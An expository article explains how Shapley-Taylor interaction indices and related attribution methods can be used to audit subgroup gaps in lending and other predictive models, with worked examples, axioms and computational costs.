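# Shapley-Taylor interaction indices for auditing subgroup differences, and the limits of causal claims

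## What an audit of subgroup differences asks

In an audit of subgroup differences, regulators, consultants or researchers examine whether a predictive model's scores differ by sex, race, age or some other grouping, and why. Lenders, employers, universities and hospitals use such models to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, do well in a job or fall ill. Some audit methods come from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing a team's earnings among its members. These methods divide each prediction among the model's inputs, and one of them, the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, also assigns amounts to combinations of inputs.

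Take a lender whose deployed model predicts denial more often for one group than for another. An outside auditor can submit applications, real or invented, and collect the answers, but has no access to the model's code, weights or training data. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), which deals with language models that act as classifiers, calls this a black-box audit and treats the pairs of query and answer as the auditor's only trusted source of information. Those pairs are enough to compute the subgroup gap:

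gap = (average output in group A) − (average output in group B)

If the output is the yes-or-no decision and the gap is zero, the model satisfies demographic parity. The output can also be a probability of default, or the log-odds, the raw score that many models compute before converting it to a probability between 0 and 1. Richer output reduces the number of samples an auditor needs. In one comparison on census data, *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) reports that an audit needed 2,349 samples on average when the auditor saw only decisions, and 708 when the auditor saw log-odds. But a gap in log-odds is a different quantity from a gap in denial rates, so an auditor has to state which one the audit measures.

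A model can favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel in the average gap between groups (Ferrara 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*). The gap also leaves out who repays. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of loan pricing on a fintech platform, found that the platform's risk model probably underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. At equal true risk, Black borrowers therefore paid lower rates than other groups, and women paid higher rates than men. An auditor could not have found either error by comparing average interest rates alone.

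### Three questions about one gap

A real dispute helps separate the questions an auditor might ask. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes a settlement with the student-loan company Earnest Operations over allegations that its AI models could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. According to *Disparate Impact Lives*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, the allegations centred on one input, the Cohort Default Rate, which is the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college. The attorney general alleged that this input led to unequal approval rates and loan terms.

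An auditor needs only a table of applicants and model outputs to check whether the college default rate is associated with the gap in denials between groups. It is if the group with more denials also tends to come from colleges with high default rates. This would be true even if the model ignored the college altogether, because any trait that is more common in the group with more denials is associated with the gap.

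A separate question is whether changing the default rate changes the model's output. The auditor answers it with an experiment on the model, submitting the same application twice with different default rates and comparing the outputs. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a person's true attributes from the values entered into the program. The entered values cause the program's output in a technical sense, whatever the causal relations among the true attributes.

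An auditor may also ask why the groups come to the model with different college default rates, or why they repay at different rates. The answer may involve college admissions, family wealth, wages, or faulty records, and querying the model will not reveal it.

A simulation in *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the Shapley-value package SHAP, shows that this last question can remain open after the other two are answered. The simulated men and women have the same true risk of default, but the women's reported income is too low. A model trained on these data predicts more defaults among women, and the scores correctly attribute the gap to reported income. They would also do so if the women really earned less. The remedy would differ, because a lender can correct faulty records but would have to decide how to treat a real difference in risk. The tutorial concludes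 that the scores alone cannot establish which situation holds.

### How a model becomes a game

In cooperative game theory, a game is a set of players and a rule that assigns a worth to every possible team. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) apply this to models in the usual way. They treat the inputs as players and the worth of a team as the model's output when only that team's inputs are present. For a model f, the value function F gives the worth F(S) of each set S of inputs. Its value is the model's prediction for the applicant when every input is present, and a starting point, normally the average prediction, when none are.

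A loan model cannot run on half an application, so when only some inputs are treated as known, the auditor has to fill in the rest. The missing values usually come from a background sample, a set of people whose values stand in for the unknown inputs. There are two common ways to choose these values.

The marginal value function keeps the applicant's known values and fills in the unknown ones from each background person in turn, without regard to the known ones. F(S) is the average of the resulting outputs. The conditional value function fills in values typical of people who share the known ones:

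marginal: F(S) = average of f(applicant's values on S, background person's values elsewhere)

conditional: F(S) = average of f among people who match the applicant on S

Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two versions, which many papers call "interventional" and "observational", agree when the inputs are statistically independent, and in general only then. The inputs in real loan files are far from independent, since income, job history and postcode are all correlated.

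Janzing and colleagues have a two-input example that makes the difference easy to see. Both inputs take the value 0 or 1, and the model's output simply equals the first, so the second is irrelevant to it. In the background sample, however, the second is always a copy of the first, and half the people have 1 on both. In loan terms, the first might be a record of late payments and the second a postcode where, as it happens, everybody with late payments lives. For an applicant with 1 on both inputs the value functions are:

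| Inputs treated as known | Marginal F | Conditional F |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| first only | 1 | 1 |
| second only | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two rules differ only in the third row. Under the marginal rule, the auditor fixes the postcode at 1 and uses the late-payment values of everyone in the sample, half of whom have no late payments, so the average stays at 1/2. Under the conditional rule, the auditor uses only people with that postcode, all of whom have late payments, so the average rises to 1.

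Each rule has a drawback. The marginal rule produced people who do not exist, with the postcode but without the late payments. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence; the model must produce an output for such a case, though its training data contained none. The conditional rule avoids impossible people but gives weight to an input that the model does not use. It is also harder to compute, since the auditor seldom knows the conditional distribution and, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, has to approximate it. According to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), this difficulty is probably why most software uses the marginal rule.

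### The Shapley value

Given a value function, the auditor still has to share out the difference between the prediction and the starting point. Suppose the inputs become known one at a time, in some order, and each input receives the change in F that occurs when it arrives. The trouble is that the shares depend on the order. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, removes this dependence by averaging over all possible orders. With n inputs, and with P standing for the set of inputs that come before input i in a given order,

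φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of { F(P with i) − F(P) }

Within any order, the changes add up to F(all) − F(none), so the Shapley values do too. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) presents the proof that no other rule has both this property and these three: a player who always adds the same amount receives that amount, relabelling the players changes nothing, and the shares in a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares in the individual games.

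Two inputs can be added in only two orders. In the postcode example, under the marginal value function, late payments add 1/2 in either order and the postcode adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 1/2 and 0. Under the conditional value function, whichever input comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/4. The formula and the model are the same in both cases, and only how missing inputs are filled in differs. The guarantee that an idle player receives nothing still holds, but it applies to the value function F, and under the conditional rule the postcode is not idle in F even though it is idle in the model f.

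On one view, which result is right depends on what the auditor wants to know. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict default on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, then set the top-ranked ones to the sample average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was largely to be expected, because their model was linear in log-odds, and in a linear model an input's marginal Shapley value is the change in output from moving that input to its average. Still, the result shows that marginal scores describe what happens to the output when somebody alters an input.

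In the same paper, the researchers fitted a mortality model to health-survey data without using body mass index, but the conditional scores still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with inputs the model uses. This can help an auditor. If a lender leaves race out of its model, marginal scores for race are zero by construction, but conditional scores can show that the model's output varies with race through other inputs. Rozenfeld rejects the conditional rule outright, arguing that it treats correlation as causation. That objection is strong when somebody reads the scores as effects of changing an input, but much weaker when the auditor only wants to know which variables are associated with the gap.

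### What a pair of inputs does together

A Shapley value is one number per input, and some of what a model does belongs to no single input. To measure the joint part for a pair, i and j, when a set T of other inputs is already known, Dhamdhere and colleagues use the discrete derivative:

F(T with i and j) − F(T with i) − F(T with j) + F(T)

F(T with i and j) − F(T with j) is the change from adding i when j is already present. F(T with i) − F(T) is the change from adding i when j is absent. The discrete derivative is the first change minus the second, so it measures how much the presence of j alters the contribution of i and, by symmetry, how much i alters that of j. If the contributions simply add up, the result is zero. A positive result means that adding i and j together raises F by more than the sum of the changes from adding each to T alone, or lowers it by less.

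*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which the Old Boys' Club Bank checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Suppose that half of all applicants are men, half have good credit, and gender and credit are independent. The chance of approval is 1/4 before anything is known about Alice, and it drops to 0 once her gender, her credit, or both are known. The discrete derivative is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1/4 = +1/4. It is positive because the two drops overlap, so together they lower the chance of approval by less than their sum. Gender and credit each have a Shapley value of −1/8.

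Urbaniak and colleagues object to such an even split because the bank never checked Alice's credit. But an auditor who has only queries and answers cannot tell this, because the approval rule, "male and good credit", gives the same answers whichever condition the bank checks first.

Averaging can do worse than split the responsibility evenly. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, construct an admissions model that uses only gender and department:

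f(g, d) = g + d − 2dg

Here g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and the two departments have d = 1 and d = −1. The university admits an applicant when f is above zero. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and is out, while a man who applies to the same department scores −1 + 1 + 2 = 2 and is in. Gender plainly decides her case. Now compute her Shapley values with the marginal value function, for a background sample in which g and d both average zero and are uncorrelated:

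| Inputs treated as known | F |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| gender | 1 |
| department | 1 |
| both | 0 |

Gender adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, when it takes F from 1 down to 0, so its average contribution is zero. Department's average is also zero, and an auditor who saw only these two scores would conclude that neither input affected the rejection. The discrimination shows up in the discrete derivative for the pair, which is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

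The zero scores in this example depend on the kind of applicant chosen and on g and d being uncorrelated. If g and d had a correlation of ρ, each score would be ρ, and the other three kinds of applicant have at least one non-zero score even without correlation. The size of the gap between women and men also depends on which output is audited. With equal numbers of each kind of applicant, women score 2 points higher than men on average, but the university admits exactly half of the women and half of the men.

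Kumar and colleagues found the same cancellation in a model trained on real data, a small decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For one reading, a light level of 320 at hour 10, the light level raises the predicted probability by 0.16 when the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 when the hour is known. The Shapley value for light is the average of these two effects, −0.04, so light appears to hardly matter, but the discrete derivative for light and hour is −0.40.

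## How the Shapley-Taylor index divides a prediction

A model with two inputs has a single discrete derivative, because there are no other inputs that could be known or unknown. In a model with more inputs, each pair has one for every set T of other inputs, and the values can differ in size and even in sign. A short explanation of a prediction can include only one number per pair, so someone has to choose a T or a way of averaging over them. Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index to make this choice for pairs and larger combinations, while requiring all the numbers to add up to the prediction minus the starting point.

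### Definition

The auditor first chooses the order k, the largest number of inputs that a component may involve. For a model with 20 inputs, k = 2 gives 20 components for single inputs and 190 for pairs, and k = 3 adds 1,140 for triples.

For a set S of any size, with |S| members, the discrete derivative is

δ_S F(T) = the sum, over all subsets W of S, of (−1)^(|S|−|W|) × F(T with W)

The discrete derivative of one input is the change in F when that input becomes known. For a pair, it is the four-term expression given earlier. For three inputs, it is how much the third changes the discrete derivative of the other two.

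The component I(S) then depends on whether S has fewer than k members:

if |S| < k: I(S) = δ_S F(∅)

if |S| = k: I(S) = the average, over all n! orders, of δ_S F(the inputs that come before every member of S)

Here ∅ is the empty set, so a component below order k measures what happens when only the members of S become known and all other inputs stay unknown. At order k, the auditor takes each possible ordering of the inputs, treats everything before the first member of S as known, computes the discrete derivative there, and averages the results.

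Nobody has to go through n! orders, because the average has a closed form. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a,

I(S) = (k/n) × the sum, over all sets T without members of S, of δ_S F(T) / C(n−1, |T|)

The weight k / (n × C(n−1, |T|)) is the probability that a random order of the inputs begins with exactly the members of T, followed by a member of S. The members of T fill the first |T| places with probability 1/C(n, |T|), the next input then belongs to S with probability k/(n − |T|), and the product of these probabilities simplifies to the weight. If k = 1, there are no components of order lower than k, and the formula is the ordinary Shapley value.

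### Three flags on a loan file

Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability of default from three yes-or-no flags: a gap in employment (g), high debts (d) and an irregular income (i). Each flag is 1 if it applies and 0 if not, and the model is

F = 0.10 + 0.05g + 0.20d + 0.15gd + 0.12gdi

An applicant with all three flags gets 0.62. The all-zero baseline is an applicant with no flags, who gets 0.10. The auditor sets every unknown flag to 0, which amounts to using a background sample of one person.

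| Flags treated as known | F |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| g | 0.15 |
| d | 0.30 |
| i | 0.10 |
| g and d | 0.50 |
| g and i | 0.15 |
| d and i | 0.30 |
| all three | 0.62 |

With k = 2, the components for single flags come from the first four rows: 0.05 for g, 0.20 for d and 0 for i. For the pair g and d, g or d comes first in four of the six orders, so nothing precedes the pair and the discrete derivative is 0.50 − 0.15 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.15. In the other two orders i comes first, and the discrete derivative is 0.62 − 0.15 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.27. The average is (4 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.27)/6 = 0.19. For g and i, the discrete derivative is 0.12 when d comes first and 0 otherwise, so the component is 0.04. The component for d and i is also 0.04, because the discrete derivative is 0.12 when g comes first and 0 otherwise.

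| Component | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.165 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| d | 0.315 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| i | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| g and d | | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| g and i | | 0.04 | 0 |
| d and i | | 0.04 | 0 |
| all three | | | 0.12 |
| sum | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Every column adds up to 0.62 − 0.10. At k = 3 the components are the coefficients of the model. At k = 2 the index has no three-way component, so it splits the three-way term's 0.12 equally among the three pairs. The pair g and i therefore has a component of 0.04, although the model has no term for those two flags without the third. An auditor who sees a non-zero component for a pair at k = 2 cannot conclude that the two inputs interact without a third.

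### Five axioms and why they leave one answer

Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the index is the only one that satisfies five axioms. The first four carry over the conditions that single out the Shapley value: linearity (for weighted sums of games), dummy (for inputs that always add the same amount), symmetry (under relabelling) and efficiency (the components add up to F(all) − F(none)). The only addition is to the dummy axiom, which now also requires every combination containing a dummy input to receive 0.

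Several interaction indices satisfy these four axioms. Adding a fifth, interaction distribution, leaves only the Shapley-Taylor index. Under this axiom, if F is a pure interaction among the members of a set T, then any smaller set inside T with fewer than k members receives 0.

The proof uses games u_T, each worth 1 when every member of T is known and 0 otherwise. Apart from a constant, any F is a weighted sum of such games. The loan model, for example, is 0.05 times the game for g, plus 0.20 times the game for d, and so on. By linearity, it is enough to find the components of each u_T. Inputs outside T are dummies, so only subsets of T can have nonzero components, and interaction distribution rules out subsets that are smaller than both T and k. If T has fewer than k members, only T itself remains, and its component is 1 by efficiency. If T has k or more members, its subsets of size k remain.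 Their components are equal by symmetry and add up to 1 by efficiency, so each is 1/C(|T|, k). For the term 0.12gdi at k = 2, each of the three pairs receives a third of 0.12, which is the 0.04 found earlier.

The fifth axiom keeps large interactions out of the components for small sets. Dhamdhere and colleagues concede that, as a result, the components of order k mix interactions of size k with all the larger ones. Raising k reduces the mixing but lengthens the explanation.

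### The link to Taylor series

The second half of the index's name comes from a result in calculus. Suppose each input becomes known with probability t, independently of the others, and let h(t) be the expected value of F. Then h(0) is F(none) and h(1) is F(all). For the loan model,

h(t) = 0.10 + 0.25t + 0.15t² + 0.12t³

A Taylor series calculates a function's value at one point from its derivatives at another, and cutting the series short leaves a remainder. If we expand h around 0 and stop after the first derivative, h(1) is the sum of h(0), which is 0.10, the first-derivative term, 0.25, and a remainder of 0.27. At k = 2, the single components add up to the first-derivative term (0.05 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.25), and the pair components add up to the remainder (0.19 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.27).

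The theorem of Dhamdhere and colleagues states that components of size j, for j below k, always sum to the j-th term of the series, and components of size k sum to the remainder. It also gives each component of size k as an average of its discrete derivative over t from 0 to 1, with weight k(1−t)^(k−1). For pairs the weight is 2(1−t), which is largest when almost nothing else is known and falls to zero as everything else becomes known. In the loan model the expected discrete derivative of g and d is 0.15 + 0.12t, and its average under this weight is again 0.19.

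So the index describes the model relative to the baseline, much as a Taylor series describes a curve relative to the point of expansion. Most of the arguments for and against the index stem from this dependence on the baseline.

### The older Shapley interaction index

The Shapley interaction index is older than the Shapley-Taylor index. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to combinations of any size in 1999. It treats the members of S as one fused player and averages the discrete derivative over the sets of inputs that come before this player in a random order. In the loan model, i comes before the fused player "g and d" half of the time, so the pair receives (0.15 + 0.27)/2 = 0.21. The other two pairs receive 0.06 each.

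The three pairs now add up to 0.33, although the interaction terms in the model add up to only 0.27. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider correcting this by giving each single input its Shapley value minus half the amounts of the pairs it belongs to. This restores the total, but the flags then receive 0.03, 0.18 and −0.02. The negative value for irregular income is hard to defend, since that flag never lowers the model's output, whatever the other two flags are. The inflation also grows with the number of inputs in the interaction. When F is a pure interaction among all n inputs, the pairs of the older index add up to n/2 instead of 1.

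The paper's other comparison uses a majority function, which equals 1 when at least half of the n inputs are known and 0 otherwise. With more than two inputs, no input reaches the threshold alone, so at k = 2 the single Shapley-Taylor components are 0 and each pair receives an equal share, 2/(n(n−1)). The older index gives every pair 0. For example, with three inputs, a pair's discrete derivative is +1 when the third input is unknown, because the two together reach the threshold, and −1 when it is known, because either one would have been enough. The older index weights the two cases equally, so they cancel. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the first case twice the weight of the second, so the result is 1/3.

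Dhamdhere and colleagues find the zero unexpected for a function that seems to consist entirely of interaction. Their criticism is perhaps a little unfair, since zero is the correct average of +1 and −1. Their objection to the totals is more serious. For three inputs, the older index assigns −2 to the full triple. As the number of inputs n grows, the sum over all sets alternates in sign and grows in magnitude without limit, while the amount to be divided stays at 1.

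### The case for a different fifth condition

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, accept the first four axioms but reject interaction distribution. They object that components below order k depend only on the model's behavior at the baseline and leave out every larger set of known inputs. The components of order k then contain everything else, which, in their view, makes them describe the model poorly.

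Faith-Shap starts from a different property of the Shapley value. For any set of known inputs, one can add up the components inside the set and compare the sum with F. Faith-Shap chooses the components that bring these sums as close as possible to F over all sets, by weighted least squares, while matching F(none) and F(all) exactly. With k = 1 the result is the Shapley value, and for higher k again only one solution satisfies the four shared axioms.

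Their main example is a team of 11 people. A person alone produces nothing, because the task needs at least two. A larger team produces one unit per person, minus a loss p for each pair, since any two people may fail to cooperate. With p = 0.1, the full team produces 11 − 5.5 = 5.5 units. Ideally, an index would show that each person adds about 1 and each pair loses about 0.1. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 per person and −0.091 per pair, while the Shapley-Taylor index at k = 2 gives 0 per person and +0.1 per pair. With p = 0.2, the full team produces nothing and all the Shapley-Taylor components are 0, even though every team of two to ten people produces something.

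The positive sign comes from one special case. When nobody else is present, two people can do a job that neither can do alone, and their discrete derivative is 1.9. With one other person present it is −1.1, and with more it is −0.1. The three indices differ only in how heavily they weight these cases:

| Index | Weight when a share t of the inputs is known | Weight on "nobody else present" | Component per pair |
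|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 2(1−t) | 18.2% | 0.1 |
| Shapley interaction | 1 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 6t(1−t) | 4.5% | −0.091 |

In a second example, the index is wrong in the opposite direction. Eleven family members can each run a wind turbine, and each extra turbine costs less than the last, so the interactions between members should be positive. But the family already owns one turbine, which makes the first member to join unusually profitable. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each member 3 and each pair −0.29, whereas Faith-Shap gives 1.20 and 0.07.

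Defenders of the Shapley-Taylor index can fairly reply to the first example that a task needing two people clearly involves an interaction, and the index reports it. They can also point out drawbacks to Faith-Shap's better fit. Applied to the loan model at k = 2, the Faith-Shap formula yields 0.03, 0.18 and −0.02 for the single flags and 0.21, 0.06 and 0.06 for the pairs, the same numbers as the repaired older index. It misses each of the six intermediate values of F by 0.02. The Shapley-Taylor components reproduce the three single-flag values exactly and miss each two-flag value by 0.04, so their total squared error is twice as large. But an auditor can confirm the Shapley-Taylor component for irregular income with two queries, while no experiment on the model corresponds to Faith-Shap's −0.02. In a majority vote among three, Faith-Shap gives each voter 1/3 and each pair 0, as if the votes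 just added up.

Raising k, the other natural reply, fails for the team of 11. At k = 3, each person still receives 0, each pair receives 1.9, and each of the 165 triples receives −0.6. The pairs and triples contribute large totals that mostly cancel, as the terms of a Taylor series do when it is evaluated far from the point of expansion.

Something similar can happen in a real test. Roder, Maguire and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining multivariate molecular diagnostic tests via Shapley values*, study a blood test that uses eight measurements to classify lung-cancer patients as Good (+1) or Poor (−1). They set the value with no measurements to 0 and classify each patient again from every subset of the eight. Suppose that for some patient every non-empty subset gives Good. Each measurement then has a Shapley-Taylor component of 1, which makes 8 in total for a result of 1, and each of the 28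 pairs has −0.25 to bring the sum back down. These values correctly describe eight measurements that can replace one another, but a reader who looked only at the single components would badly overestimate each measurement's contribution. Faith-Shap would give each measurement about 0.42 and each pair about −0.08. Dhamdhere and colleagues saw a milder form of the pattern in a random forest that predicts house prices, where most of the influential pairs had the opposite sign to their single components. They think this is probably because the inputs are correlated.

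The choice between Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap seems to depend on whether anyone cares about comparisons with the baseline. If a lender regards an applicant with a clean file as the standard case, it makes sense to ask what a given flag adds to a clean file, and the Shapley-Taylor components below order k measure exactly that. If the baseline is only a convenience, there is little reason to give it so much weight, and Faith-Shap is probably the better summary.

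### When the indices agree

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, treat the problem more generally. They start from Shapley values and add interactions one order at a time, until the explanation contains a separate term for every combination of inputs. An explanation that stops earlier must assign the higher-order interactions to the terms it includes. Ordinary Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so they cannot show whether a model is additive or has many interactions.

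One of their examples is a checkerboard function, which divides a cube into small cells and assigns them alternating values of 0 and 1. In three dimensions, knowing any two coordinates doesn't help predict the value, so the whole effect comes from the three together. A Shapley-Taylor explanation with k = 2 would assign a third of that effect to each pair. In seven dimensions, it would divide a single seven-way effect among 21 pairs, and an auditor would see many weak interactions instead of one strong one.

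Bordt and von Luxburg used the same function to find out how much data such explanations need, estimating F from samples of 100 to 1,000,000 points. When the sample was too small, spurious effects appeared for smaller combinations. These disappeared with enough data in three dimensions. In seven dimensions, the method reliably detected the true interaction, but estimating it precisely would have taken a prohibitive number of points. Estimation error matters for the Shapley-Taylor index because a single component at k = 2 is the difference between only two values of F, so any error in those values directly affects the component.

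The same paper contains the best general defence of the index. If a model has no interactions above order k, the Shapley-Taylor index, Faith-Shap and the paper's own index give identical components. The proof covers the marginal value function, and the conditional one when the inputs are independent. Without the term 0.12gdi, all three indices would give 0.05, 0.20 and 0 for the single flags and 0.15 for the pair g and d. The dispute over the fifth axiom is therefore about how to handle interactions above order k.

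An auditor has to test a deployed model to find out whether it has many interactions. On four datasets, Bordt and von Luxburg found that models without interactions were fairly accurate, and that on the more complex data some model with interactions was usually slightly better. A random forest trained to predict income nevertheless relied on interactions of very high order. Whether a model has interactions also depends on which output is analyzed. A model that is perfectly additive in log-odds has interactions in its probabilities, because the conversion from log-odds to probabilities is nonlinear.

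### One name for several formulas

Anyone who reads applied papers should check which formula stands behind the name. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, explain a model that recommends insulin doses, and state that they use the Shapley-Taylor interaction index. The formula they print weights each discrete derivative by

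(n − t − s)! t! / (n − s + 1)!

where s and t are the sizes of S and T. This is the Shapley interaction index. For the pair g and d in the loan model it gives 0.21, where the Shapley-Taylor index gives 0.19.

Their calculation differs from both formulas. He and colleagues estimate the contributions by a penalised regression on altered copies of the patient's record, with constraints that keep the explanations consistent with medical knowledge. Apart from the constraints, this resembles Tsai and colleagues' method for estimating Faith-Shap. The study's clinical findings, such as the more accurate dosing by junior doctors who used the system, do not depend on what the index is called, but the index values are not comparable with Shapley-Taylor components from other work.

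Roder and colleagues, who print both formulas correctly side by side, note that some authors define the older Shapley interaction index for a pair as half of what others do. Under the halved definition, g and d would receive 0.105. A quick check for the Shapley-Taylor index at k = 2 is that each single component must equal F with only that input minus F with no inputs.

### What it costs to compute

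The closed form for a component of order k uses the value of F for every set of inputs, and n inputs have 2^n sets. The lung-cancer test has eight measurements and therefore 256 sets, so Roder and colleagues could calculate everything exactly. Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 sets. If the auditor fills in unknown inputs from a background sample of 100 people, dividing one applicant's prediction takes more than 100 million calls to the model, and averaging over groups repeats the calculation for every person.

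Only the components of order k need many values of F, however. At k = 2, the single components need just n + 1 values. Because of efficiency, one more value, F(all), gives the sum of the pair components. In the loan model, five values are enough to show that the pairs account for 0.27 of the 0.52. The remaining values are needed to divide that 0.27 among the pairs.

Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The auditor can average over a random sample of orders, or can pick out a few influential inputs with a faster method and compute the index exactly for those. They used the second shortcut on a classifier of film reviews. In a review that says fans of whodunits "won't be disappointed", a pair that captures the negation accounted for 78% of the total change in the score. In an audit, however, choosing inputs by their Shapley values risks discarding one whose effects cancel, as gender's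 did in the admissions model of Kumar and colleagues.

Tsai and colleagues measured the cost of sampling orders. They counted how many evaluations each index needed before the average squared error of its pair components fell below 0.001:

| Index | Film reviews (15 words) | Bank marketing (17 inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction | 3,960 | 10,422 |
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |

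All of these are far below the 32,768 and 131,072 evaluations that a full calculation needs. Faith-Shap's advantage is partly due to how Tsai and colleagues estimated it. They used regression, which uses each evaluation for all components at once, but estimated the other two by sampling orders.

More recent work has improved on both approaches, but not always for this index. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) builds on KernelSHAP, a popular method that evaluates F on a sample of sets, fits a linear function to the results, and takes the Shapley values from its coefficients. PolySHAP instead fits a polynomial with terms for pairs or triples, then divides each of those terms equally among its inputs. The paper tests the method on 15 prediction problems with 8 to 101 inputs, using between n + 1 and 20,000 evaluations. With terms for triples, it had the lowest error on five of the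 tabular datasets. The gains were modest with 60 or more inputs, because the limit on evaluations then allowed only a few of the possible triples.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that if the sample includes the complement of every set in it, plain KernelSHAP gives exactly the same Shapley values as PolySHAP with terms for pairs. PolySHAP is of little direct use to an auditor who wants Shapley-Taylor components, because it outputs only one Shapley value per input. When its polynomial includes all terms up to order k, the polynomial estimates Faith-Shap.

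*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which comes closer. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to a sample of sets and their values of F, as a surrogate for F. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a simple game with known components, so the program can calculate the ensemble's interactions exactly without going through all 2^n sets. It can then use the same sample to estimate the trees' errors and add a correction.

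Thies and colleagues derive the leaf formula for ten indices and values, including the Shapley-Taylor index. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the best earlier estimators at both small and large budgets, often by orders of magnitude, and it still worked with more than 1,000 inputs. However, those accuracy results are for Shapley and Banzhaf interactions (the Banzhaf kind gives every set T the same weight). Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for problems with fewer than 30 inputs. For larger problems, they advise it only when the number of evaluations is far above n^(k−1), which in their experiments meant more than 10,000 for medium-sized problems.

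These results may not fully carry over to the Shapley-Taylor index. It gives the most weight to sets near the baseline, so errors in the trees there affect it more than they affect the older index. An auditor can check for such errors by evaluating F directly for the empty set, every single input and every pair, which takes only 211 evaluations with 20 inputs. This gives the exact discrete derivative of every pair at the baseline, which the auditor can compare with what the trees predict.

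## From single predictions to the gap between two groups

Shapley-Taylor components explain one prediction at a time, but with a suitable background sample they also explain the subgroup gap. Suppose an auditor wants to know why group 1 has a higher average output than group 0. The auditor takes the people in group 0 as the background sample and calculates components for everybody in group 1. The starting point is then the average output in group 0, so by efficiency the components of an applicant x in group 1 add up as follows:

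sum of the components of x = f(x) − (average output in group 0)

Averaging both sides over everybody in group 1 gives

sum of the average components = (average output in group 1) − (average output in group 0)

The right-hand side is the subgroup gap. The equation is exact for any model and any order k, whether or not the inputs are correlated.

The SHAP tutorial instead draws one background sample from both groups, averages each input's Shapley value among women and among men, and subtracts one average from the other. The starting point is the same for everyone and cancels out, so the differences again add up to the gap. The tutorial uses ordinary Shapley values, but the same argument holds for Shapley-Taylor components.

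If group membership is itself an input and group 0 is the background sample, the auditor has to use the marginal value function. The conditional value function would require people in group 0 who belong to group 1, and there are none.

### The case for a short audit

This equation is the best reason to use the index in audits. The auditor gets a table whose entries add up to the gap between the two groups, and needs only query access to the model and a list of people whose group is known. The parties don't have to agree on how the inputs affect one another in the outside world.

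The entries for single inputs are also easy to check at k = 2. To find the average component for income, the auditor takes files from group 0, replaces the income in each with that of a random person from group 1, and records the change in average output. The lender can repeat the experiment if it doubts the result. The entries for pairs account for the rest of the gap between the groups.

At k = 2, a model with 10 inputs has 10 single components and 45 pairs, or 55 terms. With 30 inputs, it has 30 single components and 435 pairs, or 465 terms. A list of all combinations would have 1,023 entries for 10 inputs and more than a billion for 30.

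Few people will read 465 numbers, so the auditor would sort the terms by absolute size, print the largest ten or so, and combine the rest in a single line called "all other terms", so that the column still adds up to the gap. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar remainder as a percentage. Its method also explains a difference in average prediction between two populations, but attributes it to changes in their make-up, such as the share of working applicants who earn less than $50,000. It takes these shares from the splits of a decision tree. For a forest of 100 trees that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant, the best tree left 0.4% of the difference unexplained and the worst left 31.2%. An auditor could also print the remainder as a percentage under a list of Shapley-Taylor components.

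Large omitted terms of opposite sign can cancel and leave a small remainder, so the auditor should also report the sum of the omitted terms' absolute values. Among 465 estimates from a modest sample, some will be large by chance, and sorting by size puts those at the top. To guard against this, the auditor can choose the terms using half of the people and report their values for the other half.

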